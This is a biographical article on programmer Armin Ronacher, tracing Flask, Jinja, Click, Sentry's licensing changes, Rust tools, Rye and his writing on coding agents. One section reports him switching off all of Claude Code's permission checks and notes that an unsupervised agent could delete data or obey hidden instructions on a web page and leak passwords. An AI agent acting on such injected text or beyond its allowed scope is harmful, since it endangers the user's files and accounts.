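# Armin Ronacher: from Flask and Pocoo to Sentry and Earendil

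## Pocoo, Flask and the Python libraries, 2004 to 2016

Armin Ronacher, known online as mitsuhiko, is an Austrian programmer who created Flask, one of the two most popular tools for building websites in the programming language Python. Most of his early work is open source, meaning that anyone may read, change and share the code under a public licence. Much of it consists of libraries, code that a program calls to do a particular job. Flask is a framework, which gives a program its structure and calls the functions that the programmer has written. Ronacher wrote the best known of these Python tools between 2005 and 2015. In 2015 he began working on Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. He stayed for ten years, moving more and more of his work to the language Rust. He then co-founded Earendil, a company that makes AI software, and became a prominent writer on coding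 agents, language models that read files, edit them and run commands in repeated steps to finish a programming task.

### A forum in need of software

Ronacher started programming around 2002, writing small games in QBasic at school. He then turned to a book on the programming language Delphi, most of which he ignored, and later wrote a game with a friend, *Be a Bee*. The game won second prize in the under-19 competition at the 2003 Ars Electronica festival, although he called it "horribly developed" in *Interview with Armin Ronacher* (2011), published by PyCon, the main American Python conference.

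Ronacher discovered Python through a German children's book, Gregor Lingl's *Python für Kids*, which led him to the German Python forum. The forum's administrator recommended Ubuntu, then a brand-new version of the free operating system Linux. Ubuntu's German user forum, ubuntuusers, ran on phpBB, a forum program written in PHP. In *On Programming Communities*, Ronacher (2014) recalled volunteering to make the installation look nicer and then spending "ungodly amounts of time" on the site from 2004 to about 2007. The site had a few hundred members at first, so breaking it did little harm. He edited PHP files and uploaded them straight to the server. He also left the site open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command, which is how he learned about it.

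Pocoo began as an attempt to replace phpBB on this site with a forum program written in Python. Ronacher restarted it many times as he learned. Georg Brandl, already a Python core developer, joined early and taught him a lot, including how the Python interpreter works at the C level. The project's chat channel was in German until it had ten people, who then decided to switch to English.

Brandl (2006) announced the first beta of the board in *ANN* on 10 September 2006. It had user profiles, two ways of displaying a discussion and a plugin system that let other developers change the board without editing its source code. Brandl called it a preview and said the long-term aim was to compete with phpBB. The second version was delayed. Brandl asked readers to wait a while longer, in team blog posts kept by Open Hub, a directory of open-source projects, because the developers were separating a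 general core, usable for any community site, from the forum on top of it. The board never had a stable release. The ubuntuusers web team, which included Ronacher, eventually wrote the site its own forum and wiki in Python, and Pocoo survived as the name of a group of developers and the libraries they published.

Two of those libraries, Pygments and Sphinx, ended up having little to do with forums. Pygments, which Ronacher and Brandl started in 2005 under the name Pykleur, colours the keywords, strings and comments in source code to make it easier to read. They wanted a substitute for the highlighters then available in PHP, and they competed with the developer of a Ruby highlighter over who could colour Ruby code better. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, later used Pygments. Sphinx turns plain text files into documentation. Ronacher's page of past projects describes it as another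 joint work with Brandl, first meant to replace the old system behind Python's own manual. On the blog, Brandl announced the releases of Pygments and Ronacher those of Jinja, which suggests who looked after each library.

### WSGI, Werkzeug and Jinja

Flask was later built on the other two libraries, and understanding them requires some knowledge of how a web server and a Python program communicate. A server receives a request over the network and has to pass it to the program. In the early 2000s there were several ways to do this, and a developer who wanted to support them all had to write code for each. Ronacher's example was Trac, a bug tracker whose plugin design he admired. According to *notes flask funprofit* (zormit, 2017), a set of notes on one of his talks, Trac had separate code for three kinds of server connection.

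WSGI, the Web Server Gateway Interface, was a draft standard when Ronacher came across it. It replaces all this with one agreement. The application is any Python object that the server can call like a function, and the server passes it two arguments. The first, a dictionary named `environ` by convention, holds the request's method, path and headers, along with a stream for reading any submitted data. The second, `start_response`, is a function that the application calls to set the reply's status (200 for success, 404 for a missing page) and headers. The application then returns the body as a series of byte strings. Because the agreement is the same for every server and application, a developer can also put another piece of code, called "middleware", between them, for instance to log or compress everything that passes.

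The WSGI standard is sparse, and writing a site directly against it is tedious. Werkzeug (German for "tool") does the tedious part by building a request object from `environ`, with form fields and cookies ready for use, and converting a response object into the status, headers and bytes that WSGI requires. It also does the routing, which matches a web address to the function that should answer it. Ronacher designed the routing so that each page has exactly one address. If a programmer declares an address with a slash at the end and a visitor leaves the slash out, Werkzeug redirects the visitor to the full form. In a wiki with numbered pages of results, `/wiki/page/1` can redirect to `/wiki`. Ronacher (2016), in the slides for his talk *Flask for Fun and Profit*, traced a line from PHP and Pocoo through two earlier toolkits, Colubrid and WSGITools, to Werkzeug and finally Flask.

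Jinja is a template engine, which fills a text pattern, such as a web page, with data. Ronacher began it as an improved version of the templates in Django, the other leading Python framework, for people who did not use Django. One of his posts on the Pocoo blog shows how Jinja works, using a template that loops over a list of users and prints "yourself" for the person who is logged in and the user name for everybody else. Jinja splits the template into its parts and translates it into an ordinary Python function that writes out the fixed text, looks up the names and runs the loop. It can store the translated code and reuse it for later visitors without reading the template again. A template can also inherit from another, so that many pages share one layout and each supplies only its own content. Jinja can escape the data it inserts, so that if a user types HTML into a comment field, the browser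 displays the characters instead of interpreting them as part of the page. Administrators of large server systems later adopted Jinja for their configuration files, and developers of AI applications adopted it for their prompts.

### Denied

By 2010 Python programmers had come to like microframeworks, web frameworks with a very small core. Several came as a single file that needed no outside library. To avoid dependencies, their developers had written their own WSGI code, often on top of Python's standard library. Ronacher thought this was a terrible idea, and he told PyCon that some of them had done it "just to be able to claim 'no dependencies'".

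On 1 April 2010 Ronacher released his own microframework, Denied. It too was a single file, because he had packed Werkzeug, Jinja and simplejson into a zip archive and pasted the archive into the Python file as encoded text. He filled the 160 lines of new code with ideas he disliked. One function accepted either a template's filename or its text and guessed which it had been given. Another inspected the interpreter to find out which function had called it, then used that function's name to choose a template. He wrote that nearly all of these features were modelled on existing microframeworks.

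The code was bad, but the presentation was careful. Ronacher (2010) explained two days later that the supposed author, "Eirik Lahavre", was originally meant to be Norwegian, but the Dutch friend who recorded the demonstration video could not do the accent and used a French one instead. The video presented flat files as a scalable database and the lack of any help with forms as flexibility. The website carried made-up endorsements from well-known Python programmers, along with a comment from Ronacher himself that criticized the code.

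Many people missed the joke. In *Denied*, on the software site Changelog, Reitz recommended the framework, then added that it had turned out to be an April Fool's joke and sent readers to two real alternatives. Others wrote to ask for the source code, which they already had in encoded form. The figures in the PyCon interview are 10,000 people who downloaded the video, 50,000 who viewed the website, and 50 followers and 6 forks (copies made for further work) on GitHub. Ronacher's own account refers to downloads and "hits" instead of people, so the number of people was probably smaller. He compared the 50 followers with fewer than 30 each for Werkzeug and Jinja, the real libraries in the joke framework.

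Ronacher concluded that "bold marketing is king". He now thought the websites of his own projects drove people away. Werkzeug's showed a long and honest example where a short one would have attracted more users, and Jinja's showed no code at all. The comparison of followers is weaker than it looks, since Werkzeug and Jinja were on Bitbucket, a much less popular site than GitHub, and Ronacher thought that difference immense. He also kept his technical objection. He argued that software that begins as one simple file tends to grow as complicated as what it was meant to replace, because the complications existed for a reason. His example was web.py, an early microframework of 1,000 lines that used Python's `print` statement to send text to the browser until its developers stopped doing so.

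### Flask

The account of the joke ended with a plan to write about building a microframework on top of Werkzeug, but the framework itself came first. Flask's changelog dates version 0.1, a "public preview release", to 16 April 2010. That day Simon Willison, one of the creators of Django, praised the documentation and tests of what he called a "two week old project" in *Flask 0.1 Released* (Willison, 2010). Denied dates from 1 April, which is sometimes given as Flask's date by mistake. Ronacher later recalled a month between the two, which is a little too long.

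Ronacher applied the lessons of the joke to Flask, a real framework. He gave it a name, a website with a short example and extensive documentation, put it on GitHub, and promoted it at conferences. He advertised its dependencies instead of hiding them, with the slogan "a microframework based on Werkzeug, Jinja2 and good intentions". In June 2010, *Flask Lighting Talk* (Ronacher, 2010) listed 450 lines of code, 1,000 lines of tests and 5,000 lines of documentation. By the following March, according to Ronacher's *Opening the Flask*, the code had grown to 800 lines and the tests to 1,500, with 200 printed pages of documentation. Until July 2010, Flask was a single file, like the frameworks he had mocked, but its libraries were kept outside that file.

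A complete Flask program is short. This one follows the pattern of the example that PyPI, the public index of Python packages, still shows for version 0.1:

```python
from flask import Flask
app = Flask(__name__)

@app.route("/")
def greet():
    return "Hello, world"

if __name__ == "__main__":
    app.run()
```

The first line imports the `Flask` class. The second creates the application object, which a WSGI server calls; `__name__` is Python's name for the current file, and Flask uses it to find the program's templates and images. The line with the `@` sign is a decorator, which applies to the function below it. It adds an entry to Werkzeug's routing table so that a request for `/`, the front page, leads to `greet`. The function returns plain text, which Flask wraps in a Werkzeug response with a status and headers. The last two lines start Werkzeug's small test server when somebody runs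 the file directly. The program doesn't use Jinja, but it would if `greet` ended with a call to `render_template`, with the name of a template and the values to put into it. Flask mostly connects the two libraries and determines how they work together.

Ronacher had one argument about design that he wanted Flask to make by example. Django keeps its configuration in one global settings object, and in Talk Python's *Flask web framework and much, much more* (2015), a podcast interview, he called this a huge problem, because it means that one running Python process can hold only one application. Suppose a company wants to run a shop and a blog in the same process, each with its own database. With a single settings object the second application to start would overwrite the database address of the first. In Flask each is a separate object:

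```python
shop = Flask("shop")
shop.config["DATABASE"] = "shop.db"

blog = Flask("blog")
blog.config["DATABASE"] = "blog.db"
```

Each application has its own settings and routing table. Few sites need this in daily operation, and it helps most in testing. A test can create a fresh application, which carries nothing over from earlier tests, and discard it afterwards. Flask's own test suite created about 500 applications this way. Ronacher said that Flask had helped make the pattern popular, but he did not claim to have invented it.

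Flask is less strict about the request. A function in a Flask program does not receive the current request as an argument but instead imports an object, `request`, that looks global and stands for the request the program is currently answering. This shortens small programs. In Pallets' *Design Decisions in Flask*, the maintainers concede that such objects make large applications harder to maintain and cause trouble on servers that do not work with threads, and they add that Flask "is just not designed for large applications or asynchronous servers". In the talk that zormit noted down, Ronacher defended the design by saying that every framework has some global state, such as Django's database connections, and that it is better to have it in plain view.

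### What a small core costs

Flask's core has no database layer, form handling or user accounts, and the maintainers say it will never have a database layer. Programmers' needs differ, and not every site needs a database. Ronacher attributed much of Flask's success to the fact that a newcomer can read and understand all of it. He said in the podcast that around 2007 some functions existed only inside Django or one of its rivals. He liked that Flask's small core instead encouraged libraries that did not depend on any framework, each connected to Flask by a thin extension.

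The drawback is that somebody has to choose the parts and check that they fit together. By March 2011 there were more than 30 extensions, and the Flask project had an approval process for them. Ronacher (2011) reported in *Flask at PyCon 2011* that the script for testing extensions could not handle so many, and that some were still waiting for review. Four years later he declined to recommend any of the extensions for building APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange data) because he did not know which was best. He used few extensions himself beyond those for databases, and in the 2016 talk he wrote his own code for APIs so that all of them would return data and errors in the same form. This approach gives experienced programmers control, but it leaves beginners with decisions that Django would have made for them.

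The other drawback comes from WSGI, which suits programs that answer a request and finish but works poorly for servers that must keep thousands of connections open at once. Ronacher recommended Flask for small sites with many forms and pages, for APIs and for small services within a larger system. For live two-way connections, his advice was "You don't do that with Flask". Flask has since gained support for Python's asynchronous functions, but it runs each one on a separate thread, which makes it slower than frameworks designed for them from the start.

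### Click

Ronacher took the same approach to command-line programs. Such a program receives whatever the user typed after its name as a list of strings, which it must sort into options, file names and mistakes. Python's standard module for this is `argparse`. Ronacher often wrote small scripts that did one job, and he told Talk Python that he hated adding another block of `argparse` code each time he wanted to make one presentable. So he wrote Click, short for Command Line Interface Creation Kit.

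With Click, a programmer writes an ordinary function and describes its parameters in decorators above it, much as a Flask programmer attaches an address to a function. If a function `backup` takes a file name and a number of copies, Click reads both from the command line, converts the number from text, and prints an explanation if the file name is missing. It produces the help page from the same description. Ronacher cared most about being able to combine commands. Someone with separate scripts for making and restoring backups can attach both to a single program as subcommands, and each still works as before. Flask later used Click for its `flask` command, which starts the test server.

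### From one maintainer to Pallets

By 2015 Flask had 268 contributors and more than 14,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects to bookmark them. The Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the language, had made Ronacher a fellow in 2012 and given him its Community Service Award in 2014, the year he also received a small grant from the Shuttleworth Foundation. He had just started at Sentry after three years working on server software for computer games at a company in London. He told Talk Python that he had barely touched his open-source projects in two years, apart from handling releases and at least some of the patches, and that he wanted Flask to be stable. He knew of flaws in Jinja that he would not fix because fixing them would break other people's programs.

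On 1 April 2016, six years to the day after Denied, Ronacher moved Flask and its sister libraries to a new GitHub organisation, the Pallets Projects, which he founded with Markus Unterwaditzer, David Lord and Adrian Mönnich. In his announcement, *Hello Pallets Users*, he explained that much of Flask still depended on him directly and that only he knew much of what a maintainer needed to know. Flask 0.11, the first version released under Pallets, followed on 29 May. It was very late, and the only good reason Ronacher could give was that a release becomes frightening to make once it has been postponed for long enough. He said much the same of Jinja when he published a large overhaul of it in January 2017. Every change had been an "emotional burden" once two widely used server-management tools had come to rely on Jinja, he said, and leaving bugs unfixed had not helped.

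The work has since passed largely to others. David Lord was Flask's maintainer when version 1.0 came out (Talk Python, 2018) and later became its lead maintainer. In May 2021 Pallets released new major versions of all six of its libraries on the same day. These were Flask, Werkzeug, Jinja, Click and two small security libraries, MarkupSafe and ItsDangerous. In *A bunch of releases from the Pallets projects*, Edge (2021) counted seven listed members at that time, still including Ronacher. Philip Jones, one of the newer members, had written Quart, a framework that keeps Flask's way of writing programs but does not depend on WSGI. Pallets now publishes Quart too. The most recent Flask release listed in Pallets' *Changes* is version 3.1.3, a small security fix from 18 February 2026.

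## Ten years at Sentry and the move to Rust

### From games to crash reports

Before Sentry, Ronacher worked at Fireteam, a London subsidiary of the games studio Splash Damage. Fireteam built the servers that computer games contact over the internet while people play. His credits include online services for *Batman: Arkham Origins* and *Dirty Bomb*. He did most of this work in Python, but his last project before Sentry, *Halo: The Master Chief Collection*, was mainly C++ code for the player's machine. He told Talk Python that he had split his time between games and Sentry since the start of 2015.

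David Cramer started Sentry in 2008 as a 71-line plugin for Django. Ronacher knew Cramer from a Django chat channel and contributed code to Sentry years before he worked there. At a conference in Russia in 2013, the two considered starting a company together, but nothing came of it. By late 2014 Sentry clearly had a market, and Ronacher recalled in *I'm Leaving Sentry* (2025) that the chance to help turn it into a much bigger company was "too good to pass up". When Ronacher joined, Cramer wrote in Sentry's *Welcome Armin Ronacher* that they had "only recently begun building Sentry the business".

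### One crash, from program to report

Suppose an online shop that uses Sentry contains this Python function:

```python
def shipping_label(order):
    return order.address.city.upper()
```

A customer orders a gift card and leaves the address empty. `order.address` is now `None`, Python's value for "nothing". `None` has no city, so the function fails and the customer sees an error page. Most customers who see the error leave without reporting it.

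The shop's programmer has installed Sentry's SDK (software development kit), a library that runs inside the shop's program and catches errors the program does not handle. The SDK records the error message and the stack trace (the list of function calls that led to the failure). It adds context, such as the software version and the values of nearby variables, and sends everything over the internet as one "event".

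Sentry's ingestion service receives the event. It checks which customer's project the event belongs to, removes sensitive data such as passwords, puts the event in a queue and replies at once. Other programs work through the queue. This separation matters because errors come in bursts, as when a faulty release makes thousands of customers hit the same bug within minutes. Sentry then groups events with matching stack traces, so 5,000 failed orders appear as one problem with a count of 5,000. The programmer opens it and sees that `order.address` was `None` on the second line of `shipping_label`.

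Python crashes are easier to report because their stack traces already contain function and file names. A phone app written in Swift or C++ ships as machine code, usually without those names, and a crash produces little more than a list of memory addresses. To translate these addresses, Sentry needs the debug file that the developer's tools created along with the app. Its Symbolicator service looks up each address in that file to find the function and line it came from, a process called symbolication.

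JavaScript has a similar problem. Developers compress their code before publishing it, so a whole program may be on one line with variables named `a` and `b`. A source map links each position in the compressed code to its position in the original. Sentry's list of Ronacher's posts shows that he worked on this problem for a long time. In one post he explained why source maps alone were not enough and how his team had to analyse the JavaScript itself to recover good function names. In another he argued for debug IDs, identifiers stored in both the compressed file and its source map so that a tool can match the two with certainty.

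Ronacher led the SDK and ingestion work for many years and later the internal platform teams, whose systems Sentry's other developers build on. By the time he left, Sentry had SDKs for Python, JavaScript, Swift, C++ and, most recently, game consoles. The ingestion service handled a few thousand requests per second when he began and "well over a million" in 2025. Part of that growth came from performance data, recordings of user sessions and other data that Sentry had begun to accept in addition to crashes. Some of this went back to his first days at Sentry. The company's *Welcome Dave Rosenthal*, in which Cramer introduced a new technology chief, describes how Cramer and Ronacher drew up a first specification for distributed tracing in a cabin in the Austrian mountains. Tracing follows one request through all the programs that handle it, so that a developer can see, for example, that a slow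 page is waiting for a database on another machine.

Ronacher also opened Sentry's engineering office in Vienna. He credited Daniel Griesser, its first hire, with looking after the office and growing it to 50 people. Ronacher had once expected the entire company to stop growing at 30 people.

### Open source, eventually

Anyone could download Sentry and run it on their own servers, and the company made its money by running it for customers who preferred not to. Its BSD licence, one of the most permissive, also let competitors use the code to sell the same service without paying for its development. In *Re-Licensing Sentry*, Cramer (2019) complained that funded companies had copied code, documentation and product images to build closed-source rivals. No big cloud provider was selling Sentry yet, but he considered that possibility an existential threat.

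In November 2019 Sentry switched to the Business Source License (BSL). Under Sentry's terms, people could still read, change and run the code, but they could not offer it as a commercial service. Each version of the code became open source under the Apache licence after 36 months, so competitors could freely use only code that was at least three years old.

Ronacher supported the change. In *Open Source, SaaS and Monetization* (2019), he distinguished between applications and libraries. He had always encouraged people to make money from applications but never wanted money involved in libraries. A delay would harm libraries, because a developer who wanted to reuse code would have to wait for the licence to convert or find an old version. Sentry therefore kept Symbolicator open source. Ronacher wrote that he had "absolutely no desire" to charge for Flask or Jinja. He had no answer for the many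 people who asked how to earn money from their own libraries.

Neither he nor Cramer called the BSL an open-source licence. But in 2023 Sentry published the code of Codecov, a company it had bought, under the BSL and called it open source. After an outcry, Sentry admitted the critics were right. Adam Jacob, a co-founder of the software company Chef, suggested that companies with such licences should set out their own values and find their own name for them.

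Sentry next tried the Functional Source License (FSL), released in November 2023, which Ronacher helped to draft. The BSL lets each company write its own terms for permitted use, so a lawyer has to read every company's version separately. According to Sentry's *Introducing the Functional Source License*, the FSL has fixed terms. Anyone may use the software for any purpose except a commercial product that competes with the producer's, and each version becomes open source after two years.

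The main objection is that the licence restricts users' freedom. Open Source Initiative's *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License*, written about a different restrictive licence, insists on the right to use a program for "any field of endeavor", which includes competing with its producer. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, raised a practical objection, telling InfoQ (2023) that the code people eventually get is "useless unsupported security bug-ridden code". Dotan Horovits of the software company Logz.io complained that Sentry had changed its licence yet again.

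In *FSL*, Ronacher (2023) conceded that the licence "does not qualify as Open Source" until the two years are over. He compared it with an older way of making free software, in which a small group worked in private and published code only at long intervals. Everybody accepted the result as open source, although users might wait two years for it and had no legal right to the next version. With the FSL, they can read and modify the newest code immediately, and the producer cannot take back the promise to make it open source.

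The comparison is a better reply to the complaint about waiting than to the one about freedom. When the older projects did publish, anyone could compete using their latest release, whereas a competitor using FSL code is always two years behind. Zaitsev's point also has some force, because a competitor who starts from the old version has to redo two years of security fixes. But the promise is worth more if the producer fails, because the last version also becomes free within two years, and companies that run the software themselves can keep doing so in the meantime.

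In 2024 Sentry took Jacob's advice about a name and began to call such software Fair Source. It reported that more than 10,000 organisations ran its software themselves, and that it had over 100,000 cloud customers and $100 million in annual revenue. The licences clearly did not ruin the business, though these figures don't show whether it needed them. Ronacher (2024), in *FSL*, argued that the licence suited companies better than the AGPL, an open-source licence that requires anyone running a modified version as an online service to share their changes. He was less sure when he left Sentry: "We might not have found the right solution yet".

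### Why Rust

Ronacher was interested in Rust before he joined Sentry. His blog index *Entries tagged "python"* lists *A Fresh Look at Rust* in October 2014, when he was still working on games, and *Rust for Python Programmers* on 27 May 2015, twelve days after the language reached version 1.0. In the Talk Python interview, recorded two days later, he was enthusiastic about Rust's speed and memory safety.

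Python frees memory automatically when a program has finished with it, which is convenient but costs time and space. C++ is faster but leaves more of this work to the programmer, and a program that uses memory after freeing it may crash or let an attacker in. Rust has the speed of C++, and its compiler checks the use of memory before the program ever runs. Every value has one owner at a time:

```rust
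let first = String::from("crash");
let second = first;
println!("{first}");
```

The second line makes `second` the owner of the text. The third line uses `first` to print the text, but `first` no longer owns it, so the program does not compile. The memory is freed when its owner goes out of scope, and ordinary Rust code cannot access it afterwards.

Sentry had a use for both Rust's memory efficiency and its safety. Python needs far more memory than Rust to hold the huge number of entries in a large source map. Symbolicator reads complicated files from other people's computers, so a memory error could be dangerous. Rust could work alongside Python, because a Python program can call a compiled Rust library for the heavy work. Ronacher wrote Milksnake, a tool for packaging such libraries so that Python programmers could install them in the usual way. When Sentry needed to read PDB files, the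 debug files of Windows programs, he and his colleagues improved an existing Rust library instead of keeping Windows machines just to run Microsoft's library.

He also wrote Rust code outside Sentry, including redis-rs, a library for talking to the Redis database. He built it to learn the language, and it became the most popular library of its kind. He was enthusiastic about Rust but also warned others about it. A slide in his EuroPython talk *The Catch in Rye* (Ronacher, 2024) called it "bloody complicated".

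### insta and MiniJinja

Ronacher wrote insta, a Rust library for snapshot testing, for use at Sentry. An ordinary test contains the expected answer, which the programmer has to type in and correct whenever the program changes. That is tedious if the answer is a crash report of several hundred lines. In a snapshot test, the computer stores the answer and a person checks it. Here is a test of a function that describes a crash:

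```rust
#[test]
fn describes_a_crash() {
    insta::assert_snapshot!(describe("TypeError", "save_order", 42));
}
```

On the first run there is nothing to compare with, so the test fails and insta saves the output, `TypeError in save_order, line 42`, as a proposed snapshot. The programmer runs `cargo insta review`, reads the text and accepts it. From then on the test passes as long as the output stays the same. Later somebody changes `describe` to include the file name. The test fails again, and the review command shows the difference:

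```diff
-TypeError in save_order, line 42
+TypeError in save_order (orders.py:42)
```

If the change is intentional, the programmer accepts the new line, which replaces the stored one. If not, the programmer rejects it and repairs the function. This makes long outputs easy to test, but the test can only detect that something changed. A programmer who accepts every change without reading it will store bugs as correct answers. Ronacher published the part that finds the differences as a separate library, `similar`, which other projects now use.

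MiniJinja brings Jinja's template language to Rust. Ronacher wrote it for a project that he never released, and he kept its dependencies on other libraries to a minimum. Loops, conditions and shared page layouts work much as they do in Jinja. Jinja translates templates into Python, which a Rust program does not have, so MiniJinja translates them into simple instructions and runs those itself.

MiniJinja mostly leaves out the features that Jinja borrows from Python. In a Jinja template, `{{ name.upper() }}` prints a name in capitals by calling a method of Python's text type. MiniJinja doesn't support such methods unless the programmer adds a compatibility function, but `{{ name|upper }}`, which uses Jinja's own filter, works in both. Programmers can add new kinds of tags to Jinja but not to MiniJinja. Several companies have adopted MiniJinja for AI prompts, since many language models come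 with a Jinja template that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. PyPI also lists an experimental version for use from Python.

### Rye

Rust also changed what Ronacher expected of Python. A Rust programmer installs the language with one tool, rustup, and does nearly everything else with another, Cargo. A Python beginner had to find the right version of Python, create a separate environment for each project to keep their libraries from conflicting, install the libraries, and record their exact versions for colleagues. Most of these steps had several competing tools.

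Ronacher first built Rye for himself and released it in April 2023. A new project that uses Flask takes four commands:

```
rye init shop
cd shop
rye add flask
rye sync
```

The first creates the project and the second enters its folder. The third adds Flask to the project's list of libraries, and the last downloads a suitable Python if necessary, creates the environment and installs everything. Rye did most of this by choosing existing tools and running them behind the scenes, as Cargo does. Willison (2023), in *Rye*, noted its "very strong opinions", such as hiding pip, Python's standard installer, completely.

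Willison also noticed that Ronacher had opened a public discussion titled "Should Rye exist?", which referred to a well-known comic strip in which somebody tries to unite fourteen competing standards and ends up with fifteen. Ronacher never quite settled the question. In February 2024 he reported that everyone he had given a guided tour of Rye was impressed, but software is more likely to impress people when its author is demonstrating it. Rye still had essentially one contributor, who for several months did little more than add new Python versions.

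During this time he had been talking to Charlie Marsh, the founder of Astral, a company that writes fast Python tools in Rust. In February 2024 Astral released uv as a replacement for two of the tools that Rye relied on. An installation step that used to take five seconds became almost instant. In *Rye Grows With UV* (2024) Ronacher announced that Astral would take over Rye, though he did not join the company. He called Rye a "duck-taped solution", useful for trying out ideas but too fragile to become Python's Cargo, and said its remaining problems were too big for a side project. Rye would continue as a place for experiments while Astral developed uv into the finished tool.

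uv acquired most of Rye's functions in only six months. In *Rye and uv*, Ronacher (2024) asked Python programmers to move to uv and said he wanted Rye to "cease to exist" once one tool dominated. Newcomers would then learn the best tool first, and most of the investment would go into it. This was a notable position for the author of Flask, which leaves so many choices to the programmer. He recognised the risk in relying on Astral, a company funded by venture capital, but argued that others could copy uv's code and continue the work, so even in the worst case Python would be better off than before.

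Astral maintained Rye for a while longer and then stopped. In *Rye*, Astral now directs users to uv and rules out further updates, including security updates. Astral has archived Rye on GitHub, where it has 14,300 stars, compared with 81,100 for uv. Astral is still developing uv, and its *Release 0.12.0* (2026) is dated 28 July 2026.

The risk Ronacher described became more concrete on 19 March 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Astral and add its staff to the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The deal required regulatory approval, and the companies were to stay independent until it closed. Astral's home page still describes the move as upcoming. Astral promised to keep its tools open source. Willison was optimistic about the team but pointed out that OpenAI had little experience maintaining open-source projects. He also quoted a defence of the deal, much like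 Ronacher's, that with permissive licences the worst outcome is "fork and move on".

### Leaving Sentry

Ronacher left Sentry on 31 March 2025. In his farewell post, he made no complaint about the company and wrote that leaving was "really hard". His most direct reason was that he had been very close to the founding of a company without being a founder, which had made him want to experience the rest. He also thought that both he and the world had changed in ten years. He still enjoyed making things for developers, but he wanted to build something for more people, ideally something his children would find meaningful.

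Ronacher knew that few start-ups grow as Sentry had, and he saw "a measure of hubris" in expecting it to happen twice. He said he was starting a new venture, which became Earendil, but did not say what he would build.

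## How Ronacher came to write about coding with AI agents

### From Copilot to Claude Code

In *GenAI Criticism and Moral Quandaries*, Ronacher (2025) wrote that he had used language models for learning since the early days of ChatGPT, because he is not good at learning from books. For programming, he started with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, and then moved to Cursor, a code editor with a language model built in. He took longer to accept models that act by themselves, such as coding agents. As recently as 2023, he recalled, he had been convinced that AI might kill someone.

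In April or May 2025, weeks after Ronacher left Sentry, the programmer Peter Steinberger got him hooked on Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic that runs in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. On 4 June, Ronacher (2025) wrote in *AI Changes Everything* that he now worked "almost entirely hands-off". He compared himself to an engineering lead with a "virtual programmer intern", and said that six months earlier he would not have believed he could prefer this to typing. He did not think he programmed any faster, but he felt, without measuring it, that he had gained 30% more time in his day because he could read a book while the agent worked.

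In the post, Ronacher also asked why so many programmers he respected dismissed AI. One of them was Glyph Lefkowitz, a veteran Python developer who had written at length about opting out. Lefkowitz had found the tools extremely bad, thought executives were forcing them on their staff, and complained that they left programmers with code review, which is no fun. Ronacher replied on 10 June that the staff at Sentry had started using AI first, and the company noticed when they expensed the invoices. He now reviewed far more code than he wrote, and he enjoyed it, because he could correct a model as often as he liked without worrying about how it would respond. He also expected competition to erode the AI companies' margins, and he considered it beneficial that they collected text from public websites.

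### No approval prompts

A coding agent normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, so somebody has to keep approving small steps during a long job. In *Agentic Coding Recommendations*, also from June 2025, Ronacher wrote that he disabled all permission checks. He did this with Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option and named the resulting command `claude-yolo`.

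He conceded that people could call this irresponsible and that there were "definitely risks". An agent without these checks has the same permissions as the person who started it. It can delete the wrong folder or overwrite a database, and if it reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions, it may follow them and send passwords to a stranger. Ronacher suggested running the agent in Docker, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the computer. He added that the agent worked surprisingly well without Docker if the user watched it a bit.

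Docker protects the computer's files but not online accounts. In a talk that Willison summarised later that month, Ronacher described letting Claude operate a browser signed in to his accounts. A mistake there could affect anything those accounts control. He said skipping the prompts made him far more productive. Willison had not been brave enough to skip them, and planned to do so only inside Docker.

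Most of Ronacher's other advice was about making a program easy for an agent to run and inspect. His agent sometimes tried to start the test server when it was already running. He changed the start command to print "services already running" instead of starting a second server, and the agent then checked the log file. His application emailed new users a sign-in link. In test mode it wrote the email to the log instead, so the agent could find the link, open it in a browser and test the whole sign-in without him.

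Ronacher recommended Go for new server programs because it is simple and its tests run quickly. Agents had trouble with Python features that work behind the scenes, and they lost time waiting for Python programs to start. But models did well with Flask, which he attributed to how little it changes.

### What the machine wrote

Later in June, Ronacher was comparing how well models write XML and JSON, two text formats for data. The XML was often invalid. He therefore had Claude write sloppy-xml-py, a Python library that reads it anyway. Take this line:

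```xml
<foo><p>a<p>b</foo>
```

Neither `<p>` has the closing `</p>` that XML requires, so an ordinary parser rejects the line. The library closes both and continues parsing. Claude wrote about 1,100 lines of parser code and 1,000 lines of tests, along with the documentation and the setup for publishing the package. The first version took 30 to 45 minutes, while Ronacher did something else. He had supplied the design, and he followed up with about 20 more prompts.

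In *My First Open Source AI Generated Library*, Ronacher called the library a side project that "says more about what's possible today than what's necessarily advisable". Willison disagreed and thought the code was good because an expert "stayed in full control throughout the process". That description is generous, since Ronacher said he had reviewed the code only briefly and expected it to contain a few bugs.

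By September he was using agents for his company's product. He estimated in *90%* that AI had written more than 90% of the code in one infrastructure component. That figure is a poor measure of how the work was divided, because Ronacher chose the design and kept the parts he knew the agent would not do well enough for him to approve. He gave the example of a rate limiter, which restricts how many requests each user may send. The agent's version "worked" but stored its data badly and lacked jitter, a small random delay. Without jitter, 1,000 programs told to try again in a minute will all do so at the same moment. In a passage that Willison quoted, Ronacher called such mistakes "easy to fix if you know rate limiters, dangerous if you don't".

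He was also building his own agents, which meant writing a harness, the program around a language model that gives it tools, runs its tool calls and stores the conversation. In *Agent Design Is Still Hard*, Ronacher (2025) called the work "still messy". He found that models differed too much for any of the ready-made libraries to fit. He relied heavily on what he called reinforcement, in which the harness can return a reminder along with a tool's result. For example, if an agent has to change twelve files and has just finished the tenth, the harness can repeat the goal and note that two are left. Testing was the hardest problem, because what an agent does depends on everything that came before, so a developer cannot test one prompt in isolation.

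In *A Year Of Vibes*, Ronacher (2025) counted 36 posts for 2025, almost 18% of all posts on his blog since 2007. He admitted he had "nothing beyond vibes" to justify preferring Claude to its rivals, and warned that many people who praised AI products online had a financial interest in them. He still reviewed a lot of what his agents wrote. Others had stopped doing so, some quite successfully, and he did not know what to make of that.

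Ronacher also used language models to help with his posts. He wrote in *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) that his blog had been "AI supported for about two years", and he discloses this through a link at the foot of the page. To test Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, he had a model write a short political post and then rewrote every sentence himself. Pangram still rated it as 100% AI. He concluded that a text keeps the structure a model gave it even after heavy editing. He had also noticed that he was relying on the models more, which he said "gave me pause".

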